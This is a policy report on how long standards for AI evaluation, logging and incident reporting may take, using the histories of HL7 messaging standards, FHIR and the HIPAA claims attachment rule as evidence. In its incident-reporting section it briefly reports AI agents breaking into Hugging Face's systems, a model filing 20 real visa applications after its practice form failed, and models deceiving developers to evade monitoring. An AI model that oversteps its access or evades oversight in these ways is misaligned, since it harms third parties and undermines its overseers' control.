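# How long standards for AI evaluation, logging and incident reporting will take: evidence from health data standards

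## Why AI rules depend on technical standards

A technical standard is a published, agreed specification that lets different organisations do or record something in the same way. For example, standards set the dimensions of shipping containers and the format in which laboratories send blood results to hospitals. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on standards, because legislators usually state a duty in general terms, such as testing a model before release or reporting what goes wrong, and leave standards bodies to work out the technical detail. Much of that detail is still missing for the most advanced AI systems. Health care went through a similar process to standardise its data, in some cases over three decades, and how long each step took is useful evidence of how long AI standards will take.

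### The duty to report serious incidents

Several jurisdictions now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but they define them differently. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, has a different list, which includes some events that have hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares such definitions and finds that most of those written for policy require actual harm, while several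 public incident databases also count near misses.

This affects even a regulator's simplest task, counting incidents. In 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but officials in California said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The breach therefore appears in a European count but not a Californian one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be, so even its place in the European count may have depended on the facts of the case.

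A definition also has to specify where one incident ends and the next begins. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. When the practice copy of a US government form failed to load during testing, a model searched for the form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. A regulator could log that as one incident or as 20. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures among the field's open problems.

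To compare incidents, the regulator needs a schema and a common scale of severity as well as a definition. A schema lists the fields a record must contain, with their formats and permitted values. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that public databases have incompatible schemas and lack basic details such as the AI system's version number, without which a reader cannot tell whether two reports concern the same software. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the severity of incidents was hard to determine from the entries in two databases. The European Commission's draft reporting template, published in September 2025, is a start on a schema for one law.

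Under-reporting is harder to detect, because the regulator has to notice reports that were never filed. It can compare companies, but without common terms it cannot tell whether a developer that files far fewer reports than its peers has safer models, a narrower definition of an incident, or nobody watching for them. A shared severity scale would help, because a developer that reports several grave incidents and hardly any minor ones has probably missed some. The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties.

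The reporting duty is still useful until standards are in place, because a regulator can investigate a single grave report on its own facts, whatever its format. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that reports under EU law trigger individual investigations, but that they go to different parts of the EU system and no body has a mandate to bring them together or publish them. Regulators therefore miss patterns across cases. Standards also do not have to make everything uniform. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause friction because a definition fixes legal obligations, but that several classification schemes can coexist, with one sorting incidents by cause and another by harm.

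Other duties have the same weakness. Evaluating a model means running structured tests of what it can do or how it tends to behave. If two developers each choose their own tasks and scoring, a regulator cannot tell which model is more dangerous or set a threshold that means the same thing for both.

After something goes wrong, an investigator needs logs to trace what users asked, what the AI agents did and which permissions they held, often across several companies' systems. If each company records different fields, or deletes them on a different schedule, the investigator cannot combine the logs into one sequence of events.

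All three are standards-dependent rules, meaning legal or voluntary duties that nobody can apply evenly until a technical standard sets out how to meet them. A developer can obey such a rule in good faith from the first day, and an inspector can judge the effort, but another developer and inspector may interpret the rule quite differently. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about certification, noting that assessors need concrete, measurable standards to assess against and that those meant to support the EU AI Act were still incomplete. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Unless such practices specify what a record should contain, two companies can follow them faithfully and still produce records that do not match.

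### How a standard is made

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (*standard*, 2013). Consensus and approval separate a standard from a good idea that one company has written down. Unlike a law, a standard binds people only when a law, a contract or a large customer requires it.

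Standards bodies draft these documents and vote on them. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has national standards bodies as its members and does its technical work in more than 250 committees. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which can vote, or as an observer, which can only comment. Most of the experts who write the text come from the industries concerned. ISO and the IEC share one set of procedures, CEN and CENELEC write European standards, and Health Level Seven International (HL7) writes standards for exchanging health information. Vreeman (2025), HL7's chief standards development officer, writes in *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI* that HL7 describes how to make a system's decisions traceable but does not regulate, and that others decide what to do with the information.

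The bodies differ in detail, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds the same six stages in all of them: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and review. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the rules for their version in the 21st edition of their joint directives. The national bodies on a committee first have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must approve it, and at least four or five, depending on the size of the committee, must also commit experts to the work. A working group then writes drafts until its members agree on one. The committee circulates that draft for at least eight weeks of comment, revises it, and repeats the round if necessary. All the national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of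 all votes are against. If the comments lead to technical changes, a final draft normally goes out for a further six-week vote on the same terms. Publication follows within six weeks.

Those voting and comment periods add up to only 38 weeks. Committees spend most of the time drafting and answering comments, because of how the directives define consensus. It means general agreement, without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group with a stake in the standard. Consensus does not require unanimity, so no single objector has a veto, but the committee must respond to every comment and try to resolve objections.

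Every ISO project has a standard timeframe of 36 months, with a possible one-year extension for a full International Standard, according to *Update project timeframe*, an ISO help page for committee managers. ISO has removed the 18-month and 24-month tracks it used to offer.

The 36-month figure is a planning limit, not a measured average. The period starts after the proposal vote and ends before the final one. It excludes time laboratories spend jointly testing a draft, and standards for evaluating AI may well need such testing. A committee can also spend up to 24 months on preliminary study before proposing a standard. The limits in the directives add up to about three years and eight months from proposal to publication for a project that uses all 36 months, with no preliminary study or extension. They add up to a little over six and a half years for a project that uses every allowance.

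Committees can also use quicker routes. When a subject is still developing, a committee can publish a Technical Specification after drafting and a single eight-week ballot. For an urgent market need, it can publish a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority vote, though this must be converted or withdrawn within six years. Neither route guarantees uniformity, because the directives permit competing specifications on the same subject.

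A committee must review the first edition of an International Standard within five years of publication, and a revision goes through the drafting and voting stages again. The AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need replacing more often than every five years.

### Five milestones

A standard can be "ready" in at least five senses, which can be many years apart. The right-hand column below shows what each one means for a standard for reporting AI incidents.

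| Milestone | Meaning | For incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| First usable draft | A version stable enough for early adopters to build on, often labelled "for trial use" | A few developers try out the draft form |
| Stable version | A version whose core will no longer change in ways that break existing systems | Developers can build the fields into their software without expecting to rebuild it |
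| Legal requirement | The date by which the regulated organisations must use the standard | Developers must file in the standard format |
| Majority use | More than half of the intended users employ the standard for at least one purpose | Most developers use the form, perhaps only for the gravest cases |
| Comparable use | Analysts can pool or compare records from different organisations without case-by-case repair | A regulator can count incidents, rank them and notice who is not reporting |

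A legislature can set a deadline before anyone has drafted the standard, and an industry can adopt a standard that no law requires.

Publication comes early in this sequence. A newly published ISO International Standard is at best a stable version, and nobody may have used it yet. A chart in *Standards Readiness Phases* (Bernat, 2024), a presentation for the American National Standards Institute, places industry use, conformity assessment and reference in law in an implementation phase that follows development. Conformity assessment matters because a maker's claim that its product follows the standard is not evidence that it does, so somebody has to build and run the tests.

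*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, technical and non-technical, and describes firms that do not know which of the many standards and frameworks to follow. Regulators need firms to apply standards in comparable ways when they report incidents, and the number of published standards is a poor guide to how close firms are to doing that.

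### Why look at health data

Health care has spent decades on interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange information and use it with the same meaning. It resembles AI in ways that affect how long standards take. Hospitals, laboratories and insurers are independent, so no single organisation can impose a format on the rest. They buy software from competing vendors, which may gain little by making their records easy to move. Mistakes can injure patients, so public regulators get involved and sometimes set deadlines. Regulators and standards bodies have also documented this work extensively, so its milestones can be dated.

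Faveri and colleagues studied nanotechnology, European environmental data, telecommunications and the web, and concluded, among other things, that definitions and measurement standards should come early. Health care is a closer match for AI because it has had to test systems, log what happens in them and report harm, all of which AI rules require. The results so far suggest that this work is slow. HL7 has worked for more than a decade on FHIR, its current specification for exchanging health records, yet Vreeman finds that, too often, "people still move faster and further than their health information".

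Health data standards are an imperfect guide to how long AI standards will take. AI capabilities shift every few months, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that requirements must either change at that pace or stay too abstract to guide anyone. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than hospitals, and researchers are still working out how to measure some of what an AI standard would have to cover.

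Vreeman compares running AI in health care at scale without standardised provenance to building aircraft without flight recorders. Provenance is the record of which data and which model lie behind a result. Nearly everyone in health care agrees that good provenance is necessary, Vreeman writes, but each organisation has built its own version because there was no strong business reason to share one. AI is changing that, now that some academic medical centres run more than 200 models. Vreeman thinks standardised provenance for AI is inevitable, but is unsure whether the industry will build it "proactively or reactively after a catastrophic failure".

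Vreeman predicts that standards will come but gives no date, and an officer of a standards body can be expected to believe this. The explanation for the delay is more persuasive than the prediction. People agreed in principle on a provenance standard, but nobody had enough reason to pay for one, and a disaster would supply that reason. The visa applications had a similar effect on a small scale, although the State Department processed none of them. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, and within days, according to Hoefer, it had put an official in charge of designing a reporting process.

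## HL7 messaging standards from Version 2 to FHIR

HL7 has written three generations of standards for moving patient data between computer systems. Version 2 appeared in the late 1980s and spread through hospitals without a law requiring it. Version 3, begun in the mid-1990s, was a more rigorous replacement, but few organisations outside large national programmes used it. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) began as one person's draft in 2011, and US rules now require certified record systems to support it. The same organisation wrote all three for roughly the same users, so comparing them helps separate the effects of design and money from those of the field itself.

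### Version 2

Hospital departments began buying their own minicomputers in the 1970s. The laboratory, the pharmacy and the radiology department each had a separate database, and connecting any two required custom software. One such interface cost $100,000 to $500,000 and took months of work, according to *The early history of health Level 7* (Spronk, 2026).

Simborg Systems, a start-up with four hospital customers, sold a network that linked departmental systems from different makers. The company needed those makers to send messages in its format, and in 1985 its board decided they were more likely to do so if the format were public. "We weren't trying to be charitable", its founder, Donald Simborg, told Spronk. The company and one of its customers, the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, then organised the March 1987 meeting that led to HL7. About 30 people took part, and the hospital's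 chief information officer brought some 45 colleagues so that the press would take the event seriously.

A working group of 7 to 15 people met three times that year and presented Version 1 in October, just over six months after the first meeting. Version 1 was only a proof of concept. The group could work so quickly because it could copy a similar protocol, which a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco had run since 1981 and from which Simborg's product descended. The group also chose not to seek accreditation at first, so that hospitals could use the standard as soon as possible. Members approved Version 2.0 by a show of hands. HL7 presented it in September 1988, and vendors used it mainly for demonstrations. Version 2.1, which added laboratory results, followed in June 1990.

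A Version 2 message is a few lines of text. This invented example reports a blood glucose result:

```
MSH|^~\&|LAB|NORTH|EHR|SOUTH|202601050930||ORU^R01|0001|P|2.3
PID|1||12345||DOE^JANE||19700101|F
OBR|1||A17|GLU^Glucose|||202601050900
OBX|1|NM|GLU^Glucose||5.4|mmol/L|3.9-5.5|N|||F
```

Each line is a segment, and vertical bars separate its fields. The MSH segment gives the sender, the receiver, the time and the type of message. PID identifies the patient, OBR identifies the test, and OBX gives the result, here 5.4 millimoles per litre, within the normal range of 3.9 to 5.5. A programmer can read and write such messages without special tools. The main alternative at the time, which labelled every value, did not work in COBOL, the language the big mainframe vendors used.

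Two vertical bars in a row mark an empty field. Most fields in Version 2 are optional, and a site can add its own segments. One hospital might therefore put the patient's number in the third field of the patient identification segment (PID) and another in the fourth. One laboratory might send the code GLU for glucose, another might send a number, and another might leave out the normal range. All of these messages can conform to the standard. Before two systems could exchange results, engineers on both sides had to agree which fields to fill and which codes to use, then write a translation for any remaining differences. The standard made that negotiation much shorter, but engineers still had to repeat it for each connection.

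HL7's marketing in the early 1990s claimed that the standard cut the cost of an interface from about $100,000 to about $10,000. The largest vendors, which earned money from custom interfaces, thought this wildly exaggerated. Both sides had an interest in the number, but hospitals began to demand HL7 support from their suppliers, which suggests that the saving was real. Small vendors used the standard to get into hospitals that a single large supplier had dominated. The large vendors joined HL7 between about 1989 and 1991, partly to keep an eye on it, and no regulator had to force hospitals or vendors to take these steps.

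HL7 also had a rival in MEDIX, a committee that the engineering association IEEE set up in 1987 to write a medical data standard, probably with a more modern design. MEDIX never published a standard, partly because it was difficult to agree on a data model, according to Spronk. HL7 avoided this problem because its segments implied a model that nobody had to agree on. Leaving the model implicit helped HL7 to finish, but it also caused much of the local variation.

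HL7 became an accredited US standards organisation in 1994, and its *TSC Product List V2* dates the first Version 2 release approved as a national standard to 1996. The same document, from about 2009, calls Version 2 the "workhorse" of clinical data exchange and arguably the most widely implemented health care standard in the world. Version 2 is still in use, and *HL7 v2 Explained* (Subramanian, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports that hospitals rarely upgrade and that releases from 1997 and 1999 remain extremely common on older connections.

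### Version 3

The inconsistency in Version 2 was partly HL7's own doing, because each of its committees maintained its own segments without checking them against the others'. To try to fix this, HL7 set up a data modelling committee around 1990, and in April 1996 it decided to build a Reference Information Model (RIM), a single description of everything a health message might refer to. Every Version 3 message would derive from the RIM (Spronk, 2022, *History of the HL7 RIM and HL7 version 3*).

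The model took years to finalise. By 1999 it had 130 classes, or types of thing, with 987 attributes between them. A redesign then cut the classes to fewer than two dozen by moving the detail into codes. For example, a single class could represent a blood test that had been ordered, scheduled or performed, with a "mood" code to show which. HL7 published version 1.0 of the model in 2001 and in 2003 made it normative, HL7's term for content that has passed a final ballot. The first approved message standards listed in HL7's *Product V3* also date from 2003, seven years after the decision to build the model.

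HL7 called its method "design by constraint". A committee started from the RIM and narrowed it to one area of health care, such as patient administration, and then to one kind of message. Countries, projects and individual sites narrowed the result further. Since every field traced back to the same model, any two systems should have interpreted a field the same way.

In practice, much of the variation came back in another form. According to the comparison with Version 3 in HL7's FHIR *Release 5*, the international models had to stay broad and abstract so that everyone could narrow them. Each narrower model had its own schema, which was often incompatible with the schema it came from. HL7 alone had ten reusable international models of a patient, with different field names and structures, and national bodies added more.

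In August 2011 Grahame Grieve, who had helped to lead HL7's work on the Version 3 method, published *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* on the blog Health Intersections. Grieve accepted that people with enough skill and resources could make Version 3 work, but argued that it had failed because it had not become the general solution HL7 wanted and could not take the organisation any further.

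Grieve gave several reasons. The main aim of Version 3 was consistency, but HL7 had not caused most of the inconsistency in health data. Hospitals organise care in different ways, and a message format cannot change that. Later changes took so much work that modellers had to do everything in advance, and their models were too large for anyone to implement without a big programme and expert insiders. HL7 had also kept the design independent of any particular technology, which added more work. It had tried to satisfy too many kinds of implementer and satisfied none of them.

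Grieve also argued that the RIM had created "semantic interoperability but not clinical interoperability", and that people discovered the difference only when they tried to use the RIM. Two systems could agree on the formal meaning of a record that was still of little use to a doctor. This seems to me the most serious of the charges, because it concerns both what HL7 produced and its practice of testing ideas late, which delayed the discovery of mistakes.

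A day later, in Health Intersections' *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011), Grieve argued that Version 3 had succeeded. He wrote that several national health programmes had needed more than Version 2 could reasonably offer, that Version 3 was their only real choice, and that they made it work despite the difficulty. Spronk lists England, the Netherlands, Finland, Estonia and parts of Canada among its users by 2011. Grieve added that the effort had left HL7 with a thoroughly examined model, a large collection of clinical requirements and a successful document format, the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA). Readers who replied to the posts made similar points and added the Version 3 format for drug labels, which US regulators had made compulsory. Grieve summed up the debate in Health Intersections' *v3 has failed* (2011) and judged the case that Version 3 had failed to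 be slightly stronger.

The two cases are compatible, because where Version 3 succeeded, there was usually a national programme or regulator that could choose the standard, pay for scarce experts and require others to follow. Elsewhere, Version 2 already worked and HL7 had promised to keep extending it, so a hospital that switched faced a large cost for a benefit that depended on everyone else switching too. Adoption of Version 3 messaging in the United States stayed very low. In September 2011 the critical blog HL7 Watch, in *Some random news items* (2011), reported the research firm Gartner's verdict that it had "fallen off the hype cycle". Spronk writes that development of Version 3 fell to near zero within a few years of FHIR's arrival.

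### CDA documents and the SMART study

CDA outlasted the Version 3 messages. A CDA document, such as a discharge summary, contains both text for clinicians and coded entries for software, so a doctor can still read it if the receiving system cannot interpret the codes. Hospitals could therefore benefit from CDA before they had agreed on every code, much as they could with Version 2. Grieve thought CDA had succeeded almost in spite of the Version 3 method.

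The United States adopted a more specific set of templates, Consolidated CDA (C-CDA), while US subsidies were moving most hospitals onto electronic records. A federal certification programme tested record systems for conformance to C-CDA, so certified products should have produced documents that other certified products could use.

D'Amore, Mandel, Kreda and colleagues tested this in 2014 in a study for the SMART C-CDA Collaborative. They contacted 107 health technology organisations, of which 44 responded, according to Healthcare Innovation's *C-CDA Documents Omit Key Clinical Information, Researchers Find*. They collected 91 sample documents from 21 products. They ran these through an open-source parser, a validator used in certification and an automated scoring tool, and inspected documents by hand. They then discussed the results with the vendors to learn how each had interpreted the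 specification. The researchers recorded 615 errors and differences in how products expressed data, and grouped the important ones into 11 trouble spots.

Some of the 615 were mistakes, but others were differences that the standard allowed. These permitted differences repeat Version 2's problem with optional fields, even though HL7 had designed this format with much more rigour and a government had tested it. Better testing would catch the mistakes, but removing the permitted differences would require a stricter standard.

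The study is limited because the vendors supplied the samples. The documents may not resemble those that hospitals sent for real patients, and companies with weak products were perhaps less likely to take part. The researchers also noted that the harm from a trouble spot depends on how the recipient uses the document. A person reading one summary can often work around a missing item, but software pooling thousands of summaries may not be able to. SMART Health IT's *C-CDAs*, a later reply by the team, adds that the participating vendors would not have been surprised by the results. It repeats the team's advice to publish better examples, validate codes, reduce optional data and monitor the documents that hospitals actually exchange. A follow-up, *Interoperability progress and remaining data quality barriers of certified health information technologies*, examined documents from 52 products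 certified to a newer version of C-CDA and found progress, but also remaining barriers.

### How HL7 developed FHIR

By 2011 HL7 had set up a Fresh Look Task Force to consider what standard it would write if it started again. Grieve drafted a proposal between May and August of that year, alongside a day job, and modelled it on the web interface of Highrise, a product from outside health care. In *Letter to RFH Readers*, dated 13 August, Grieve (2011) hoped that programmers and managers could look at the draft for a few minutes, understand it and go and build something. *Five years of FHIR* (Spronk, 2016) records that an HL7 working group accepted the proposal as a project on 11 September, after a warm reception.

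FHIR divides health information into resources, which are small records such as a patient, an observation or a prescription. Each resource has a defined set of fields, makes sense by itself and has a web address. A program with permission can ask a hospital's server for `Patient/123` to get that patient's details, or search for `Observation?patient=123` to get the patient's measurements. Many other web services work this way, so developers do not need to learn a separate technology for health care.

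HL7 limits the size of each FHIR resource with an "80% rule". A field belongs in the core if roughly 80% of the systems that hold that kind of record would support it. Rarer fields go into extensions, which are labelled so that other software can recognise them as additions. FHIR has one patient resource where Version 3 had ten patient models. A country or project can write a profile, which narrows the resource or adds extensions for local needs without changing the underlying format. People can still vary what they send, but FHIR gives them a standard way to declare the variation.

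HL7 releases FHIR for trial use before making any of it stable, so early versions can change in ways that break existing software. HL7's *Version History* (2014) dates the first trial release to 3 February 2014. Some lists give September 2014, when HL7 issued a technical update. Two more trial releases followed in October 2015 and February 2017, according to HL7's *Release 5 Ballot*. Release 4, published on 27 December 2018, was the first with normative content, which HL7 promises to keep compatible with existing software.

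Parts of FHIR mature at different speeds, so HL7 grades them separately. The scale runs from 0 to 5, with normative status above that. To reach level 2, a resource must work in tests between at least three independently developed systems. Level 5 requires, among other things, at least five independent production systems in more than one country. The patient resource became normative in Release 4, as NIH's *FHIR Versions* notes, while many others stayed at lower levels. A hospital could therefore rely on the stable parts without waiting for the rest.

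Much of the testing happens at connectathons, events where programmers from different organisations try to make their software exchange data. HL7 prepares drafts for particular events, such as its Connectathon 14 in San Antonio. Vendors had already tested their Version 2 connections together before a New Orleans trade show in 1988. At a connectathon, two teams that have read a sentence in the standard differently can find out the same afternoon, whereas people learned about some basic problems with Version 3 only after years of modelling.

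FHIR began in 2011, but Grieve modelled most of its first resources directly on Version 3 components. He mapped them to the RIM but hid the RIM from implementers. Spronk, who helped to promote FHIR inside HL7, thinks the resources would have been much harder to bring to maturity without the Version 3 models. FHIR took seven years to get from first draft to Release 4, and would almost certainly have taken longer if HL7 had needed to work out the clinical content from scratch. Any estimate of how long a new standard takes that is based on FHIR should therefore allow for the fifteen years of modelling that preceded it.

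FHIR kept changing after Release 4. MITRE's *History of FHIR* counts 49 resources in the first trial version and, more recently, 145. Release 5, in March 2023, was another trial-use release. In 2026 HL7 held a second full ballot on Release 6, proposing to make all the implementable content normative. HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* says at least one more ballot is certain. Fifteen years after the first draft, only part of FHIR is formally stable.

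### The 2020 rule and the hospital surveys

In 2015 the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme, added a requirement for an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to request data from another. The requirement did not name a standard, but many developers chose FHIR. NIH's *History of FHIR* reports that by 2019, 87% of US hospitals were using certified products with FHIR interfaces. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which called for access to electronic records through APIs "without special effort". The rule implementing this, which ONC finalised in 2020, named FHIR and gave certified developers until 31 December 2022 to provide a standard interface for patient and population services.

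ONC required a limited number of software companies, whose products it already certified, to provide the interface, and thousands of hospitals relied on these suppliers for it. More than 95% of certified developers met the requirements by the end of 2022, according to ONC's *Checking In on Hospital EHR APIs*.

The best evidence on whether hospitals then used the interface comes from a technology survey that the American Hospital Association runs with ONC funding. The association invites the chief executive of every US hospital to take part and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's technology answer. In 2024, 2,253 non-federal acute-care hospitals (51%) responded. ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences, such as size and ownership, between hospitals that responded and those that did not.

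The share of hospitals that let patients access their records through a FHIR interface rose from about 55% in 2021 to about two-thirds in 2022. ONC's *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* (2026) reports that 71% offered access through FHIR or another standards-based interface in 2024. About nine in ten hospitals offered access through some kind of API in both 2022 and 2024, so the recent growth came mostly from hospitals switching to a standard interface rather than offering access for the first time.

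These figures are generous, because a hospital counts even if it offers access at only some of its inpatient or outpatient sites, and the survey does not measure how many patients use it. Availability also varied widely between hospitals. Among those using one of the three market-leading record systems, 74% offered standards-based access, compared with 48% of the rest. The share was 77% for hospitals in larger hospital systems and 57% for independent ones.

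The standard is less common when hospitals exchange data with other companies' technology, such as monitoring devices, telehealth services and scheduling tools. The table gives the share of hospitals that did so for at least one purpose in 2024.

| Type of exchange | By any method | Through a standards-based API |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in clinical data | 91% | 52% |
| Sending out clinical data | 83% | 39% |
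| Bringing in administrative data | 87% | 35% |
| Sending out administrative data | 86% | 32% |

The survey's categories are part of the explanation. Its "other methods" category includes proprietary interfaces, but also an "HL7 interface", which usually means Version 2. A hospital that receives data through a Version 2 connection from 1999 is using a standard, though ONC does not count the connection as a standards-based API. The hospital has already paid for that connection, and replacing it with FHIR would mean paying again for data it already receives.

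The rule's scope also affected adoption. It required an interface for patient and population services, and hospitals adopted FHIR most widely for patient access. Scheduling and quality reporting had no equivalent regulatory push. ONC finalised FHIR-based certification criteria for prior authorisation, the process of getting an insurer's approval before treatment, only in 2025, after the survey. However, 48% of hospitals let patients submit their own data through a standards-based API, although no rule required it.

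Software companies have their own reasons to keep using proprietary interfaces. *A national survey of digital health company experiences* (Barker, Maisel and colleagues, 2024) drew responses from 141 of 713 companies whose products connect to record systems, between June and November 2022. Of the respondents, 73% had used a standards-based API in a live product, 68% had used a proprietary one, and 57% had used both. On average they found the standard interfaces less work to set up and maintain, but they complained of high fees, a lack of realistic test data and missing data elements. The missing data helps explain why so many use both. If the standard interface lacks one item that a product needs, the company has to build a proprietary connection anyway, and might as well send everything through it.

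Most names on the researchers' list came from record vendors' public app galleries, so the survey probably under-represents companies that tried to connect and gave up. The obstacles may therefore be greater than its results indicate.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. Health Data Management's *Moving down the road to practical uses for interoperability* (2026) describes a survey of 101 experts in 63 countries that found continued growth in FHIR adoption. Interoperability experts do not represent health care as a whole, and the sample is too small to estimate any country's adoption rate.

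### Dates for the five milestones

The dates below are the closest matches to the five milestones. Some of them involve judgement.

| Milestone | Version 2 | Version 3 | FHIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | March 1987, founding meeting | April 1996, decision to build the RIM | August 2011, first draft |
| First usable draft | September 1988 (2.0) or June 1990 (2.1) | About 2001, for the model | February 2014 |
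| Stable version | About 1992 | 2003 for the first parts | December 2018 for the first parts |
| Legal requirement | None during its spread | Particular uses only, such as US drug labels | 31 December 2022, for certified US developers |
| Majority use | By about 2009, probably much earlier | Not reached in the US | 2021, for patient access in US hospitals |
| Comparable use | Not reached | No evidence that it was reached | Not reached |

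Spronk estimates that Version 2 and the HL7 organisation had settled down by 1992. The standard received formal national approval in 1996, by which time hospitals had long been using it. I have found no count that shows when it reached majority use, so I can only give 2009 as an upper limit, based on HL7's own description of how widespread the standard was.

FHIR took two and a half years to go from first draft to trial version, a little over seven years to reach its first stable content and more than eleven to reach the legal deadline. The share of hospitals offering patients a FHIR interface passed half after ONC announced that deadline but before it arrived. Developers were already preparing their products, and many had adopted FHIR before the 2020 rule, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of the rule from growth that would have happened anyway. The date of majority adoption also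 depends on a loose definition, which counts a hospital that uses FHIR for only one purpose. Some hospitals also use FHIR to send data to other companies' technology, but it had not reached a majority of hospitals for this use by 2024.

Version 2 spread without a law requiring it, but hospitals had a financial reason to adopt it. A hospital that bought a standard interface saved money on that purchase, whether or not other hospitals did the same. An AI developer that files an incident report in a common format gets no such saving, since most of the benefit goes to the regulator and to other developers. FHIR's adoption through regulation is therefore probably the better comparison for incident reporting.

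None of the three standards has clearly reached comparable use. In 2023, 70% of US hospitals at least sometimes sent, received, searched for and integrated patient records electronically by some method, but only 43% did so routinely, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to 'routine' use, ONC says*. In the same article, 42% of hospitals said their clinicians used outside data when treating patients. In *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, a national US survey, fewer than a third of family doctors said they often received outside information automatically in their record system, and even those doctors frequently found the information hard to locate or use.

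## A US health claims standard required in 1996 and due in 2028

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of August 1996 required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to adopt standards for nine kinds of electronic transaction in health care, including claims attachments, the documents that support a health insurance claim. Health care providers and insurers have until 26 May 2028 to comply with the attachment standard, almost 32 years after the law. The industry had to wait for this standard after the law required it, whereas FHIR existed for years before a US rule required anyone to support it.

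### What a claims attachment is

A doctor's claim for payment has set fields for details such as the patient, the diagnosis and the procedure. Sometimes the insurer needs more than this to decide whether to pay, so it asks for a scan, a laboratory result or a clinical note. HHS's final rule, *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026), gives the example of an operation that has no billing code. The insurer cannot tell from the claim what the surgeon did, so it asks for the surgeon's note of the operation.

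Under the new standard, the insurer sends an electronic request containing its reference number for the claim and a code for the type of document it wants. The code comes from LOINC, a public catalogue of names for tests and clinical documents. The surgeon's office replies with a second message that contains the note in HL7's CDA document format. The reference number lets the insurer's software match the note to the claim. If an insurer always wants a certain document for a certain treatment, the provider can send it without waiting for a request.

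X12, a standards body for business transactions, wrote the request and the envelope. HL7 wrote the rules for the contents, and the Regenstrief Institute, a research organisation, maintains LOINC. The attachment standard works only if the products of all three are compatible.

### From the 1996 law to the 2028 deadline

| Date | Event | Years after HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | Congress passes HIPAA | 0 |
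| August 2000 | HHS adopts standards for claims and other transactions, but not attachments | 4.0 |
| September 2005 | HHS first proposes an attachment standard | 9.1 |
| March 2012 | HHS's advisers call it premature to recommend one | 15.5 |
| January 2014 | Deadline for adoption under a 2010 law passes | 17.4 |
| July 2016 | The advisers report that the standards are ready | 19.9 |
| December 2022 | HHS makes a second proposal | 26.3 |
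| March 2026 | HHS publishes the final rule | 29.6 |
| May 2028 | Providers and insurers must comply | 31.8 |

The 2005 proposal covered six kinds of attachment, including ambulance records and laboratory results. It specified the questions an insurer could ask in each, according to VUMC's *HIPAA Claims Attachments*, which reprints an official announcement. HHS's *HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2005), a November notice, extended the comment period because the industry wanted more time to review such a technical rule. Commenters then argued that the standards were not technically mature and that the industry was not ready to exchange clinical data electronically. HHS found this persuasive and dropped the proposal. Electronic attachments have to come from electronic records, and many doctors and hospitals kept theirs on paper at the time.

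In 2010 the Affordable Care Act repeated the instruction and added dates. HHS was to adopt a standard by 1 January 2014, to take effect by 1 January 2016, and could issue the rule before taking comments. But in March 2012 the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS on such standards by law, said it was too early to recommend any. In June 2013 it recommended adopting some initial standards by 2016. In July 2016 it reported that updated versions were ready for use and that industry witnesses were unanimously eager for them.

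HHS did not publish a new proposal until December 2022, and it left out part of the regulatory text. It corrected the omission in March 2023, allowed another 30 days for comments, and published the final rule three years later. HHS acknowledges that the rule came more than ten years after the deadline in the 2010 law. That deadline applied only to HHS, since providers and insurers had nothing to comply with until it chose a standard. The EU, by contrast, has dealt with late standards by formally postponing some duties under its AI Act.

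### What the industry used in the meantime

Providers sent attachments by fax and post, or uploaded them to insurers' websites. One commenter complained that every insurer had a different portal with its own username and password. CAQH, a non-profit that surveys the industry's paperwork, found that only 32% of medical attachments were fully electronic in 2024. Staff took an average of 11 minutes to submit an attachment by hand and 3 minutes to submit it electronically.

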